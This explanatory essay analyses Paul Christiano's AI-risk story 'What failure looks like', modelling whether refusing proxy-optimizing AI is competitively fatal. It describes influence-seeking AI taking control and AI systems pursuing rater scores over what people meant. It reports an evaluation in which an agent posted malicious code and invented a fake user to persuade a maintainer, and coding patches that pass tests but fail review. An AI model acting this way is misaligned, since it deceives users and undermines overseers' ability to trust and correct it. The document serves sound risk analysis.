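# Why refusing proxy-optimizing AI is assumed to be competitively fatal in Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like"

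## What the 2019 story says, and where competition enters it

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the American computer scientist Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that artificial intelligence could cause slowly, perhaps without any moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. The essay was published on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk, and became a standard reference in the debate on AI safety. Its story depends on a claim about competition. People who notice that human judgment is losing influence over events could refuse to use the AI systems responsible, but in the story this does not save them, because they lose ground to rivals who keep using the systems. Christiano makes this claim in a single sentence about states.

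Christiano's 2019 story is an alternative to the familiar picture in which a single powerful, malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. It has two parts, both of which start from a failure to solve intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user wants. This doesn't depend on how capable the system is, so an aligned system can still make mistakes and a very capable one can be unaligned. Part I is about capable systems that pursue a measurable target but fail to achieve what the target was meant to represent.

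### Goals that trial and error can reach

Part I begins with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. The persuader can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for an action that will get him to vote for Alice. Both methods work because the result comes soon and is easy to measure. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice is different, because the answer depends on whether her election would help create the society he wants, and the helper gets no quick result by which to judge the advice. Data still help, but the helper has to understand the situation well enough to know what to learn from them.

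An easy-to-measure goal, then, is one whose achievement somebody can check cheaply and soon enough to learn by trial and error. Christiano gives five pairs:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what that person knows about the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction people report | Helping them live good lives |
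| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

The two goals in each row usually move together, so people use the left one as a proxy for the right one. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Problems start when people pursue the proxy hard, because they can improve it without getting what they want. A police force can reduce the number of crimes it records by preventing crime or by making crimes tedious to report. Donald Hobson, commenting under Christiano's post, imagined an AI system that lowers the recorded crime rate by lengthening the report forms, and another that keeps cars driving in circles so that they do not count as standing in a traffic jam.

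Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people start targeting it. Christiano does not use the name, and niplav, who later reviewed the post on LessWrong, thought Part I should have linked to the law or explained how its claim differs.

One difference between AI and human organizations is the scale of the search. Tobias Baumann asked in the comments why AI should worsen a fault that human organizations already have. Christiano answered that "machine learning" largely refers to trying many things and doing more of what works, or considering many things and picking the one with the best predicted result. His example of winning Bob's vote uses the same two methods. Better machine learning therefore helps with the items in the left-hand column sooner than with those in the right-hand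 column, and the gap between them widens. Christiano granted that he was forecasting the likely technology, not describing a necessary feature of AI.

For now, people can steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. In Christiano's story, that power fades as reasoning developed by trial and error overtakes human reasoning. People try to harness the new methods by building proxies for what they care about, which work for a time. Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until most of the profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Shareholders who want to spend their gains on improving the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating people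 who would complain. Legislators win support for laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually they create that impression by weakening the public's ability to perceive the problems. The commenter Zvi asked whether this was a forecast or a description of current events, which is a fair question because Christiano expects machine learning to amplify institutional habits that already favour measurable goals.

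At first, people recognize failing proxies, improve them, and forbid the worst abuses. Hobson expected this to keep working, because a system that learns by trial and error would have to cause several public scandals before it found a trick that nobody notices, and each scandal would slow adoption. Christiano expects the repairs to fail because success at repair is also hard to measure. As the overall system grows more complex, finding and fixing bad proxies becomes too difficult for unaided human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too, and the repair process then pursues a measurable objective of its own. Millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals also work against large reforms. Hobson and Christiano disagree about whether people will still be able to recognize bad results.

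By then much of the public has a vague sense that something is wrong, and populist movements push for reform without much direction. Educated people disagree in good faith. People really are getting richer for a while, and in the short term the forces at work look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper".

Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training can favour such systems by accident, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. They only appear to pursue the proxies that people gave them, which the systems in Part I actually do pursue. Influence-seeking systems may seize control abruptly once society could no longer recover from many of them failing at the same time.

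### One sentence about states

The obvious way to avoid the failure in Part I is to decline to use proxy-optimizing AI (AI systems that somebody trained or chose because they score well on a proxy) and keep slower human judgment in the decisions that matter. Christiano dismisses this option in half a sentence, writing that some states may "put on the brakes" but will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

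Christiano adds in the same sentence that appearing prosperous is one of the measurable goals the incomprehensible system is working toward. If the prosperity of states that keep adopting AI is partly appearance, a state that holds back will look further behind than it is, and its voters may abandon the policy for a bad reason. This mechanism differs from a real loss of output or military strength and would take different evidence to establish, but Christiano doesn't distinguish the two.

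Christiano also doesn't explain why states that slow AI adoption would fall behind. His argument assumes that delegation, which means letting an AI system make decisions that people no longer check in substance, makes a country richer and stronger than its more cautious rivals. Yet the economy he describes ends in extortion, theft and captured regulators, and it is not obvious that it would outgrow a slower, more honest one. Perhaps the real gains come early and the damage late, as his remark about people getting richer for a while suggests. He does not say how large the gap would be, or how far a state can fall behind before it has to give in. He also does not discuss whether a state could slow adoption in some fields but not others, or whether several states could slow it together. The post contains no historical case of a country that turned down a technology and suffered for it.

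Christiano does not even assert that refusing proxy-optimizing AI is competitively fatal for firms or individuals. Readers have to infer it from his remarks that human reasoning will grow weaker relative to trial and error and eventually be unable to compete with systematic manipulation. A company whose managers won't exploit their customers presumably loses sales or investors to a less scrupulous one, but less profitable companies don't necessarily disappear just because markets measure success by profit. No market removes a voter or a small investor who ignores AI advice. The danger to such a person is being targeted by other people's AI systems, and refusing to use one offers little protection from that.

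Part II adds that mitigation may be expensive without a good technical solution, and that a large effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines might be too, but neither remark mentions a rival. Where competition does come up in Part II, it is partly a safeguard, because influence-seeking patterns can come to dominate a complex system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back.

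The fullest version of the competitive argument on the page came from Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum. He suggested that companies run by AI could merge more easily than companies run by people, because AI systems can become copies of one another and avoid the usual difficulties of coordination. Some countries might forbid such mergers for reasons of safety or ideology. Others would allow them to gain an international advantage, until a single AI controlled a whole economy, overtook the rest of humanity and turned on it. Christiano replied that this would worsen the risks he had in mind without changing their general form. He wanted a story that held under something close to business as usual, so that readers could separate it from aggravating factors such as war. This makes the word "militarily" puzzling, because in a world without war, a state that falls behind militarily loses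 bargaining power, but it is unclear what else it loses, or how soon.

### The conditions he attached

The story assumes that people fail to solve intent alignment, though Christiano thought they would more likely succeed. He told Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In his median failure case, people still prevent the most overt disasters, such as AI systems killing people, for what feels to them like a long time. This hope depended on people having access to AI that behaves well and can help defend them against AI that does not, even if some companies were careless. The competitive step therefore applies to a world where people must choose between poorly aligned AI and none.

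Christiano's second condition is that AI is deployed throughout the economy and the state, which he thought less likely the faster AI improves. With a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would occur inside one laboratory. Competition among ordinary firms, or among the states that host them, would then matter much less, since most of them would never have had the chance to use or refuse the technology.

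The remaining conditions concern time. In the comments, Christiano wrote that he expected possibly catastrophic AI only shortly before "the singularity", when AI drives extremely fast technological and economic change. The period Part I describes might look brief to an onlooker. He called Part I misleading about this, especially its last sentence, about humanity spreading through the stars. An outright takeover by robots might follow within about a year, depending on how early alignment went wrong.

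A short period means that anyone who refuses has to hold out for less time, but under explosive growth even a small delay leaves them far behind. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every year while the other stands still, the second is an eighth the size of the first after three years. If the first grew at 3% a year instead, the second would still be about 92% of its size. "Rapidly" is much easier to believe with annual doubling, but the post itself, unlike the comments, gives readers little reason to expect such fast growth.

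Christiano later tied the two parts closer together. In a clarification that the commenter Mau quoted under the post, he counted the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and called power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. (The researcher Sam Clarke had offered five reasons in 2020 why the problem might become permanent.) On this account, competition has to explain only how the world comes to depend on AI systems, because the systems themselves then prevent a return.

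### The warning of November 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, and in November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety that Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto. *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation) lists one evening each on alignment, oversight and coordination. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, quotes his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with a person who wanted to stop them as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

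Christiano is less optimistic than he was in 2019. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that when Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The outcome he now fears is closer to Part II, but his explanation still starts with training that rewards an AI system for scoring well on a proxy and not for real help. His example, which Field describes, comes from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano also expects large parts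 of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they will have to rely on AI to review AI, which is the stage at which repairs began to fail in the 2019 story.

Field's article offers no reason why people could not decline. Christiano did address the question for AI developers in the lectures, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Each developer reasons that "if I don't do this, someone else will", and the result is a race to the bottom. He also fears that by the time the United States concludes that further development is unsafe, the technology will already have reached an adversary. The United States would then have to continue development it considers dangerous or stop while another country went on.

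This adds a mechanism to the 2019 sentence about states. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from a few days later, records his view that slowing down in the middle of rapid progress would be "very costly and painful", partly because powerful systems, or the methods for building them, could leak or be stolen. He still wants developers to slow down now by not training bigger and smarter models while they build better safeguards. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he also said in the interview that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He estimated that adequate security would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. So the disadvantage of holding back, which he stated without qualification in 2019, now depends partly on security measures and agreements that people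 could put in place. His reported argument covers the companies that make AI and the governments that oversee them, but not a bank or a hospital that would rather keep relying on its own staff's judgment.

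## What it means for refusal to be fatal

Suppose one hospital leaves decisions about treatment to its doctors while another hands them to proxy-optimizing AI. An actor that keeps human judgment in a decision is a refuser, and a rival that delegates the decision to proxy-optimizing AI is an adopter. Whether the refusing hospital suffers for its choice depends on several things at once. Christiano never listed them, but his argument needs five premises:

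1. AI makes measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals.
2. The measured result decides who wins.
3. The competition is strong enough to shrink or remove those who fall behind.
4. No rule binds all the rivals.
5. No alternative keeps both control and performance.

If any one of them is false, the refuser may be fine. The adopting hospital gains little by cutting its recorded waiting times and its cost per patient if patients and insurers choose hospitals by how many people recover. A large endowment might keep the refusing hospital open anyway. A regulator could require a doctor's decision in every hospital, or doctors with a good AI adviser might match the adopter's numbers while staying in charge.

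In 2019 Christiano argued at length only for premise 1. He came closer to stating premises 4 and 5 in an interview on Filan's AI risk podcast (2021). When Filan asked why people could not take back work they had delegated to AI, Christiano answered that if nothing else gets things done comparably well, people have no "nice way to opt out", and that opting out together might be a very hard coordination problem. He also repeated that the AI systems might by then stop anyone who tried to opt out, but this does not explain why an actor that never delegated would lose.

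### Lower returns, a smaller share or elimination

Premise 3 covers outcomes of very different severity. A refuser might earn lower returns than if it had adopted AI. Its share of all money and power might shrink, even while it grows richer. Or it might be eliminated, as when a company goes bankrupt or a state loses its independence. Lower profits at a cautious firm are evidence only of lower returns, and the firm's survival for another ten years would rule out only elimination.

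Christiano means the shrinking share. This is clearest from a 2021 exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, who had read the 2019 story as a claim about competitive pressure. On that reading, corporations that decline to use AI optimized for short-term profit might go bankrupt or face angry shareholders. Ngo doubted that the pressure would be strong enough, because most institutions have slack, meaning they can perform below their best and still survive. He argued that the biggest technology companies held huge cash reserves, that governments could punish firms that caused serious harm, and that it was unclear what would make a police department hand over so much power to AI.

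Christiano replied that he was "not positing any change in the strength of competition". In his account, measurable goals become easier to pursue relative to other goals. Firms, governments and people have a mix of goals, and those whose goals are measurable are more successful and so control a growing fraction of resources. Human reasoning loses out "in relative terms", which he considered compatible with people benefiting enormously from AI. He did write that successful organizations "outcompete" others. He also disagreed fairly strongly with Ngo about how much competition there is, but he did not think his argument depended on it. Ngo later added a note to his essay saying that he had apparently misread the story.

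Slack is a good objection to the prediction that those who refuse will be eliminated, but a weaker one to the prediction that their share will shrink. A company with enough cash can stay in business for decades while it loses market share. Christiano still needs some version of premise 3, because competition at its present strength has to turn better results into more resources. A profitable firm can do this by reinvesting its earnings. It is much less obvious that a police department can, since reporting less crime doesn't let it expand into neighbouring cities. Law enforcement and legislation, two of the four examples in Part I of the 2019 story, concern bodies that don't grow by reinvesting what they earn.

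Christiano explains why a smaller share of a larger total matters in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay about whether people could keep up with unaligned AI by copying its strategies. He thinks the range of possible long-term futures depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can influence yet. Barring extinction, present decisions mainly affect how much weight different preferences will have when somebody chooses among those futures. That weight comes from flexible influence, meaning money, power and other resources that can later be used for many different ends. If the influence behind everyone else's preferences grows tenfold and the influence behind yours only doubles, your preferences count for less.

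Normally a group could protect its share of influence by copying its rivals. If building a very capable AI is a good way to gain influence, people with other aims can build one too and use the influence for those aims. Christiano's first and most important exception is a world in which people know how to build smart AI but not aligned AI. In that world, building one works only for someone who wants what the AI happens to want. Refusers face this problem because copying the adopters would mean giving up the judgment they are trying to keep.

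The economist Robin Hanson objected that the 2019 story requires AI systems to extract implausibly large gains from the people they work for. Asked about this, Christiano said that people would be better off in absolute terms unless conflict made them worse off, but would lose influence relative to AI, or to other people who used AI well. He compared the situation to the effect of China's rise on Americans. Defining the loss as one of relative influence makes his claim easier to defend and less alarming to many of the people it concerns. Such a loss matters to a state or movement that wants a say in the long-term future, but a hospital that wants to treat its patients well has no particular reason to care about its share of the world economy.

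A small share can become dangerous when property is insecure. In a 2018 interview, Christiano said that if everyone's possessions were completely safe, a person could opt out of the risk by taking some land and resources and going slowly. He said this doesn't work because of violent conflict, and because most resources, especially in space, are still unclaimed, so whoever develops technology faster gets more of them without attacking anybody. He called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, but then estimated that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition, because many people would still use AI to get richer.

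### How quickly a share shrinks

A simple model makes the claim about shares more precise. Suppose refusers start with a share s0 of all wealth and adopters have the rest, and each group grows at a steady rate. After t years the refusers' share is

s(t) = s0 / (s0 + (1 − s0)e^(gt))

where g is the gap in log growth rates, that is, the logarithm of the adopters' yearly growth factor minus the logarithm of the refusers'. If adopters grow by 10% a year and refusers by 3%, g is ln(1.10) − ln(1.03), or about 0.066. The formula comes from dividing the refusers' wealth by the total. Growth common to both groups cancels out, so only the gap matters.

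| From equal starts | Refusers' share after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers grow 3% a year, adopters 10% | 21% | 3.6% |
| Refusers grow 3% a year, adopters 4% | 45% | 38% |
| Adopters gain 30% once, then both grow 3% | 43% | 43% |

In all three cases, the refusers are about 1.8 times as rich after 20 years as they were at the start, and about 4.4 times as rich after 50. With the large gap, their share still nearly disappears. With a gap of one percentage point, they hold more than a third after 50 years, which few people would call fatal. If their rivals instead get a single 30% gain, the refusers' share falls to 43% and stays there.

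Refusal is fatal only if it creates a lasting gap in growth. Christiano's strategy-stealing essay similarly separates lasting advantages from one-time ones. He imagines an unaligned AI that has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of them on shaping the long-term future, while people spend only a tenth of theirs on it. The AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. He calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and suggests that the majority could win some of it back, for example by taxing savers.

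It can be hard to tell a one-off gain from a lasting difference in growth. Suppose a firm and its rivals start with equal wealth. If AI makes the firm 30% richer once, its rivals keep 43% of the total. If AI instead raises the firm's yearly return on capital by 30%, say from 10% to 13%, and everyone reinvests everything, the rivals' share falls to about 21% after 50 years. An experiment in which workers with AI finish a task 30% faster does not distinguish these cases. If refusers can buy the adopters' cheaper goods or copy their inventions, they grow faster too, and the gap narrows.

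A large head start only delays the refusers' decline. If they begin with 90% of all wealth and grow at 3% a year while adopters grow at 10%, their share falls to half after about 33 years. It then follows the same path as the share of refusers who began with half.

Christiano expects events to move much faster than this. He told Filan that the cost of getting a given result from AI tends to halve in roughly a year. His best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. If adopters and refusers started with equal wealth, and adopters doubled theirs every year while refusers grew theirs at 3%, refusers would hold 3.5% of the total after five years. With adopters growing at 10%, it would take about fifty years for the refusers' share to fall that far. For an actor that expects ordinary growth, the main question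 is how large the gap with adopters would be, which depends a good deal on what exactly the actor has refused.

### Four ways to decline

Christiano's remark about states that "put on the brakes" could describe several policies. The strictest is to use no AI at all. A milder one is to reserve certain decisions, such as prison sentences or the use of weapons, for people and allow AI everywhere else. A state could also let AI propose all kinds of decisions but have a person check each one. Or it could use only AI whose reasoning people understand.

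Christiano described the difficulty with the last of these in the 2018 interview. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works. If they always reject proposals they don't understand, they permanently give up a large space of things their AI could do, and they lose more when more of the best designs lie in that space.

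In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo offers a way to sort these disadvantages. He wrote about rival AI systems, but his distinctions also apply to organizations that use them. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, with speed counted as part of performance. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more than they do to build or run, and date-competitive if people can create it as soon as the others, or not much later.

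| What the actor declines | Where it mainly loses |
|---|---|
| All AI | Performance and cost, in everything it does |
| AI for certain decisions | Performance and cost, in those decisions only |
| Any decision that no person has checked | Cost, because it pays for the checkers; performance, where speed matters |
| AI whose reasoning people don't understand | Performance; also date, if it has to wait for methods of understanding AI |

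A LessWrong commenter on *Three kinds of competitiveness* pointed out that people can usually trade performance for cost, so they may as well treat the two as one. This is true of many of the cases in the table. For example, a bank that checks every loan can lend as quickly as before if it pays for more staff. But it isn't true of decisions that must be made in milliseconds, because hiring more people doesn't make any one of them read faster. An actor may also be tempted to save money by giving each checker more decisions than anyone could examine, but it is then in effect delegating those decisions and no longer counts as refusing.

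How much these losses matter depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo describes a gradual economic takeover, in which the world economy accelerates over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate it, with nobody holding most of the power. The values of the AI designs with the best combination of performance and cost then shape the future, and it hardly matters who came first. In another of his scenarios, several powerful factions struggle for the world mainly through propaganda and alliances. The quality of advice matters far more there than its price, so a faction could afford to pay for human checks but might lose if it rejected every plan it didn't understand. In a third, one AI system improves so fast that its owners gain control, and a rival system that is twice as good at half the price loses because it takes 100 days longer to build.

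Christiano's Part I is closest to the gradual takeover. In that setting, an actor that only waits, perhaps until a safer system is available, would suffer something like the one-off loss in the table of shares. If it grew at 3% a year for two years while its rivals grew at 10%, its share would fall from 50% to about 47%, then stop falling once its growth rate matched theirs. If the rivals doubled their wealth every year, the same delay would reduce its share to 21%.

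Kokotajlo worries that an unaligned AI can cut ethical corners that an aligned one will not, and that small advantages have time to add up in a long competition over cost and performance. But he is not sure that scruples are much of a disadvantage, even in the long run. The gains from cutting those corners may be small, and they would then decide the outcome only if competition were extremely intense.

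### Why two rivals might both adopt

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) explains why rivals might not refuse together, even if delegation is bad for everyone in the end. Companies and governments have short-term objectives such as profit or re-election. Those that decline to use AI fall behind on these objectives and lose influence, even if they can see that the proxies are failing. Clarke calls this a collective action problem, because each actor gains by doing what leaves all of them worse off. His example is a police chief who realizes that a cheap predictive algorithm is biased against people of colour. Dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime rate and hurt the chief's career, so the department keeps using it.

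Clarke gives no numbers, so this example applies the model of shares to assumed ones. Suppose two rivals, A and B, start with equal wealth and compete for 20 years. Each grows by 3% a year if it refuses and by 10% if it adopts, but an adopter controls only 70% of what it owns, because the rest serves proxies it never wanted. The payoffs below are the percentages of all wealth that A and B control at the end, with A's listed first.

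| Adopters grow 10% a year | B refuses | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 50, 50 | 21, 55 |
| A adopts | 55, 21 | 35, 35 |

If B refuses, A gets 55 by adopting and 50 by refusing. If B adopts, A gets 35 by adopting and 21 by refusing. A therefore does better by adopting in either case, and so does B. Both adopt and get 35 each, although each could have had 50 if both had refused.

Now change one number, the adopters' growth rate, from 10% to 4%.

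| Adopters grow 4% a year | B refuses | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 50, 50 | 45, 38 |
| A adopts | 38, 45 | 35, 35 |

Refusing is now better whatever the other side does. Adoption still brings faster growth, but over 20 years the extra growth doesn't make up for the lost control. With these assumptions, refusing is always better if adopters grow by less than about 6.2% a year, and adopting is always better if they grow by more than about 7.8%. Between those rates, each actor does best by matching its rival, so two actors who trusted each other could both safely refuse. A longer competition lowers the thresholds. Over 50 years, a lone refuser would be better off adopting once adopters grow by about 4.3% a year.

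A rule that penalizes adoption can have a similar effect. If adopters grow by 10% but lose 10 points as a penalty, adopting alone yields 45, less than the 50 from refusing together. But if the other side adopts, refusing yields only 21 and adopting yields 25, so the rule works only if each side believes the other will comply.

*Safety and performance with competing managers* models two fictional AI companies and finds the same kind of trap. Each manager's chance of winning equals their company's share of total performance, and a disaster lowers every manager's payoff by a fixed amount. Both companies would do best if both acted safely, yet in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own choice, both take risks. The chance of avoiding a disaster depends on the safety of both companies, so a careful company can still be harmed by its rival's carelessness. My table of payoffs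 leaves out this kind of harm, because in it a refuser keeps full control of what it owns. If the adopters' AI systems manipulated or robbed refusers, a lone refuser would end up with less than 21.

The 70% figure matters as much as the growth rate. Suppose both rivals adopt and grow at 10% a year for 20 years. If each controls less than about 42% of its wealth, either would have kept more real influence by refusing alone. In Christiano's story, control eventually falls very low, so an adopter that wins the competition for wealth can do little with it. In the interview with Filan, he compared the result to a person who is rich on paper but whose instructions to subordinates somehow never lead to anything.

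Actors who could foresee this would have a strong reason to refuse, even alone. The trap is most plausible if control fades late, or if people fail to notice it fading. Suppose two rivals believe they will keep full control of everything they own. Each expects 79 from adopting alone, 21 from refusing alone, and 50 if both make the same choice. Both will adopt, and they will see no sign of a mistake in the figures they look at.

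## Whether AI favours goals that are easy to measure

The first premise of Christiano's argument, that AI makes measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals, rests on how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This requires a very large number of scores, so each one has to take little effort to produce and arrive soon enough for the developer to act on it.

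Suppose an automatic test costs one cent to run and half an hour of an expert's time costs $50. A developer with $1 million can buy 100 million test results or 20,000 expert reviews. Delay limits training too, because when an outcome takes a year to appear, the developer can run many attempts at once but learn from them only once a year. A system trained under these limits gets far more practice at passing tests than at satisfying experts, and very little at producing results that last.

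For example, Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, trained its SWE-2 model with the reward R = S − λC (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). S is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the attempt's cost, and λ sets how heavily that cost counts. Two programs that succeed at the same cost earn the same reward, even if one will be much harder to maintain, unless the check for success also covers maintainability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, suggests in its *Research Update* (2025) that AI may do better on tasks that software can grade than on other tasks, because developers rely on rewards that software can check.

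But before reinforcement learning, these systems learn to predict huge amounts of text, where each next word provides an easily obtained training signal. The text also contains a lot about what people mean by vague requests. This matters for an objection Richard Ngo raised in his 2021 exchange with Christiano.

### Systems that can follow vague instructions

Ngo argued that the harms in Christiano's story, such as extortion or hiding a police department's failures from people looking for them, require planning over months. A narrow system trained on a single metric could hardly learn to do this, because the developer has no quick way to measure whether a type of extortion will lead to an arrest several months later. A system that could do it would have to reason about as broadly as a person. People can learn a new task from a few examples and a loosely worded request, and Ngo saw no reason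 why an AI flexible enough to be dangerous couldn't do the same. He therefore expected the bias toward measurable goals to weaken as systems became more general.

Christiano agreed that such a system would understand what it was doing. In his view, the developers are the ones using trial and error, because they don't understand how their systems reach decisions. They try many systems and keep the ones whose results look good. When a goal gives them no results to select by, making the systems more intelligent doesn't help them choose which to keep.

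The two then disagreed about what a system learns when people reward it for following instructions. Ngo thought that training on a wide range of instructions would teach a general motive to follow them, which would carry over to long tasks. He found this more plausible than learning to "reduce reported crime", since reducing reports over ten minutes has little in common with reducing them over ten years. Christiano replied that "do what the rater would score highly" is as natural a lesson as "do what was meant", and may even earn more reward. If a reader grades research reports and sometimes misses an error, a system that aims at good grades will score at least as well as one that aims at true reports.

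Ngo pointed out that a system receives instructions as input but need not see its scores, and that for most of its training it would be too poor at fooling people for the difference to matter. Christiano thought models were already close to forming simple representations of how people graded them. He put the chance that a serious effort would produce the intended lesson between about 25% and 75%, and Ngo had no strong opinion on how likely the bad lesson was. Christiano's version of the premise therefore allows for AI that understands vague requests perfectly well, and requires only that developers cannot reliably select for systems that act on that understanding.

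### Feedback for training and feedback for deployment

The most useful part of the exchange was Ngo's distinction between training feedback, which is cheap enough to use on every attempt, and deployment feedback, which people use to decide whether to release a system or keep using it. OpenAI acted on deployment feedback when it withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. A company can spend a year studying one deployed system, which it could not do for each of a million training attempts. Another participant guessed that deployment feedback could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per judgment as training feedback.

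Ngo expected the gap between the two to be large. He imagined thousands of researchers spending years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. A system that had received only the easily collected feedback would have had no practice at fooling them, so they would probably notice if it was doing harm. Developers would also drop systems that did badly after deployment, which could in principle favour systems that hide their faults. But each round of selection takes so long that Ngo thought the effect would be weak.

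Christiano expected a much smaller gap. Developers want systems that do well after deployment, so they will design training to anticipate how the systems will be judged then. He thought developers could collect 10,000 historical examples of plans that ran for a year, and that a system which already understood the world might need very little such data. If training works for tasks lasting anywhere from a second to a month, it has covered six orders of magnitude, and reaching two years takes only about one more. He regarded short-term and long-term feedback as the same sort of thing, differing in how hard they are to collect, and what people really want as something else that nobody can define cleanly.

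The size of this gap affects how far those who refuse the AI fall behind. If the gap is large, an adopter's AI does well in training but disappoints over a year of real business, so the adopter gains less and has a good chance of finding out why. If it is small, the adopter gets strong results on whatever its customers, investors or voters check, and the remaining failures are the ones that nobody checks. Christiano's story depends on the gap being small. Better training can therefore put refusers further behind without bringing anyone closer to what they really want.

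### Why this weakness and not another

In a comment on Christiano's 2019 post, Tobias Baumann asked why AI would worsen a long-standing human failing. He saw the difficulty with hard-to-measure goals as a limit of current methods and thought a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue such goals too. Christiano conceded the point but added that overcoming this weakness would in a real sense require solving alignment. If he is right, a new training technique that only makes systems smarter will not remove the problem. But then the premise that AI favours easily measured goals depends on his assumption that alignment fails, and a reader who expects alignment to succeed has little reason to accept it.

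The commenter John_Maxwell proposed applying trial and error to the measurements themselves, by testing many of them and keeping those that generalize best. Judging which ones generalize requires a better measurement, which takes more effort. The developer would need it only occasionally, so this is a practical way to get more use out of limited expert judgment.

In 2019 a LessWrong user called Grue_Slinky asked why Christiano had singled out measurability. The user pointed out that machine learning also does better with huge datasets than with small ones and was weak at learning what causes what, and that anyone could write a story of disaster around each of these limits. A country's GDP, for example, is easy to measure but has at most a few hundred data points, far too few for deep learning. GDP growth is not easy to measure in the sense that matters here, though, because a quarterly figure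 doesn't let anyone learn by trial and error. The general question is harder to answer. One person replied that deep learning would probably overcome the other limits in time, and that doing what people measure instead of what they mean was the one most likely to remain. Nobody in the discussion offered much evidence for this forecast.

Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of the problem by the end of the 2010s, although companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning. Programming is now a much better place to look, because software can test a program automatically and the people who will maintain the program can say whether they would accept it.

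### What automatic tests miss

In a 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's patches (proposed changes to the program) passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that the projects could accept unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The patches that failed the tests had these faults about as often, which suggests that passing the tests is a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work, although four patches is a very small sample.

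METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, which turned a 34% rate into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

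This is better evidence for premise 1 than a list of AI errors would be, because Christiano claims that AI will widen a bias people already have. But the human patches had advantages. The projects had already accepted them, and a reviewer might have recognized some. The models had one attempt each and no reviewer feedback. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the faults, and it does not claim that the models are incapable of better work.

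*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition built around the maintainers' standard. Maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Software checks some of the criteria, and a language model grades qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written standard. A patch that violates an essential criterion scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted share of the points.

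One of the tasks was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. A user would see the same text either way, so a test that only checked the printed text would not catch the shortcut. But if somebody later changed where warnings go, the first line would end up in one place and the rest in another. The maintainer made the shortcut grounds for rejection. The problem would appear later and affect someone else, as with many of the goals in Christiano's right-hand column.

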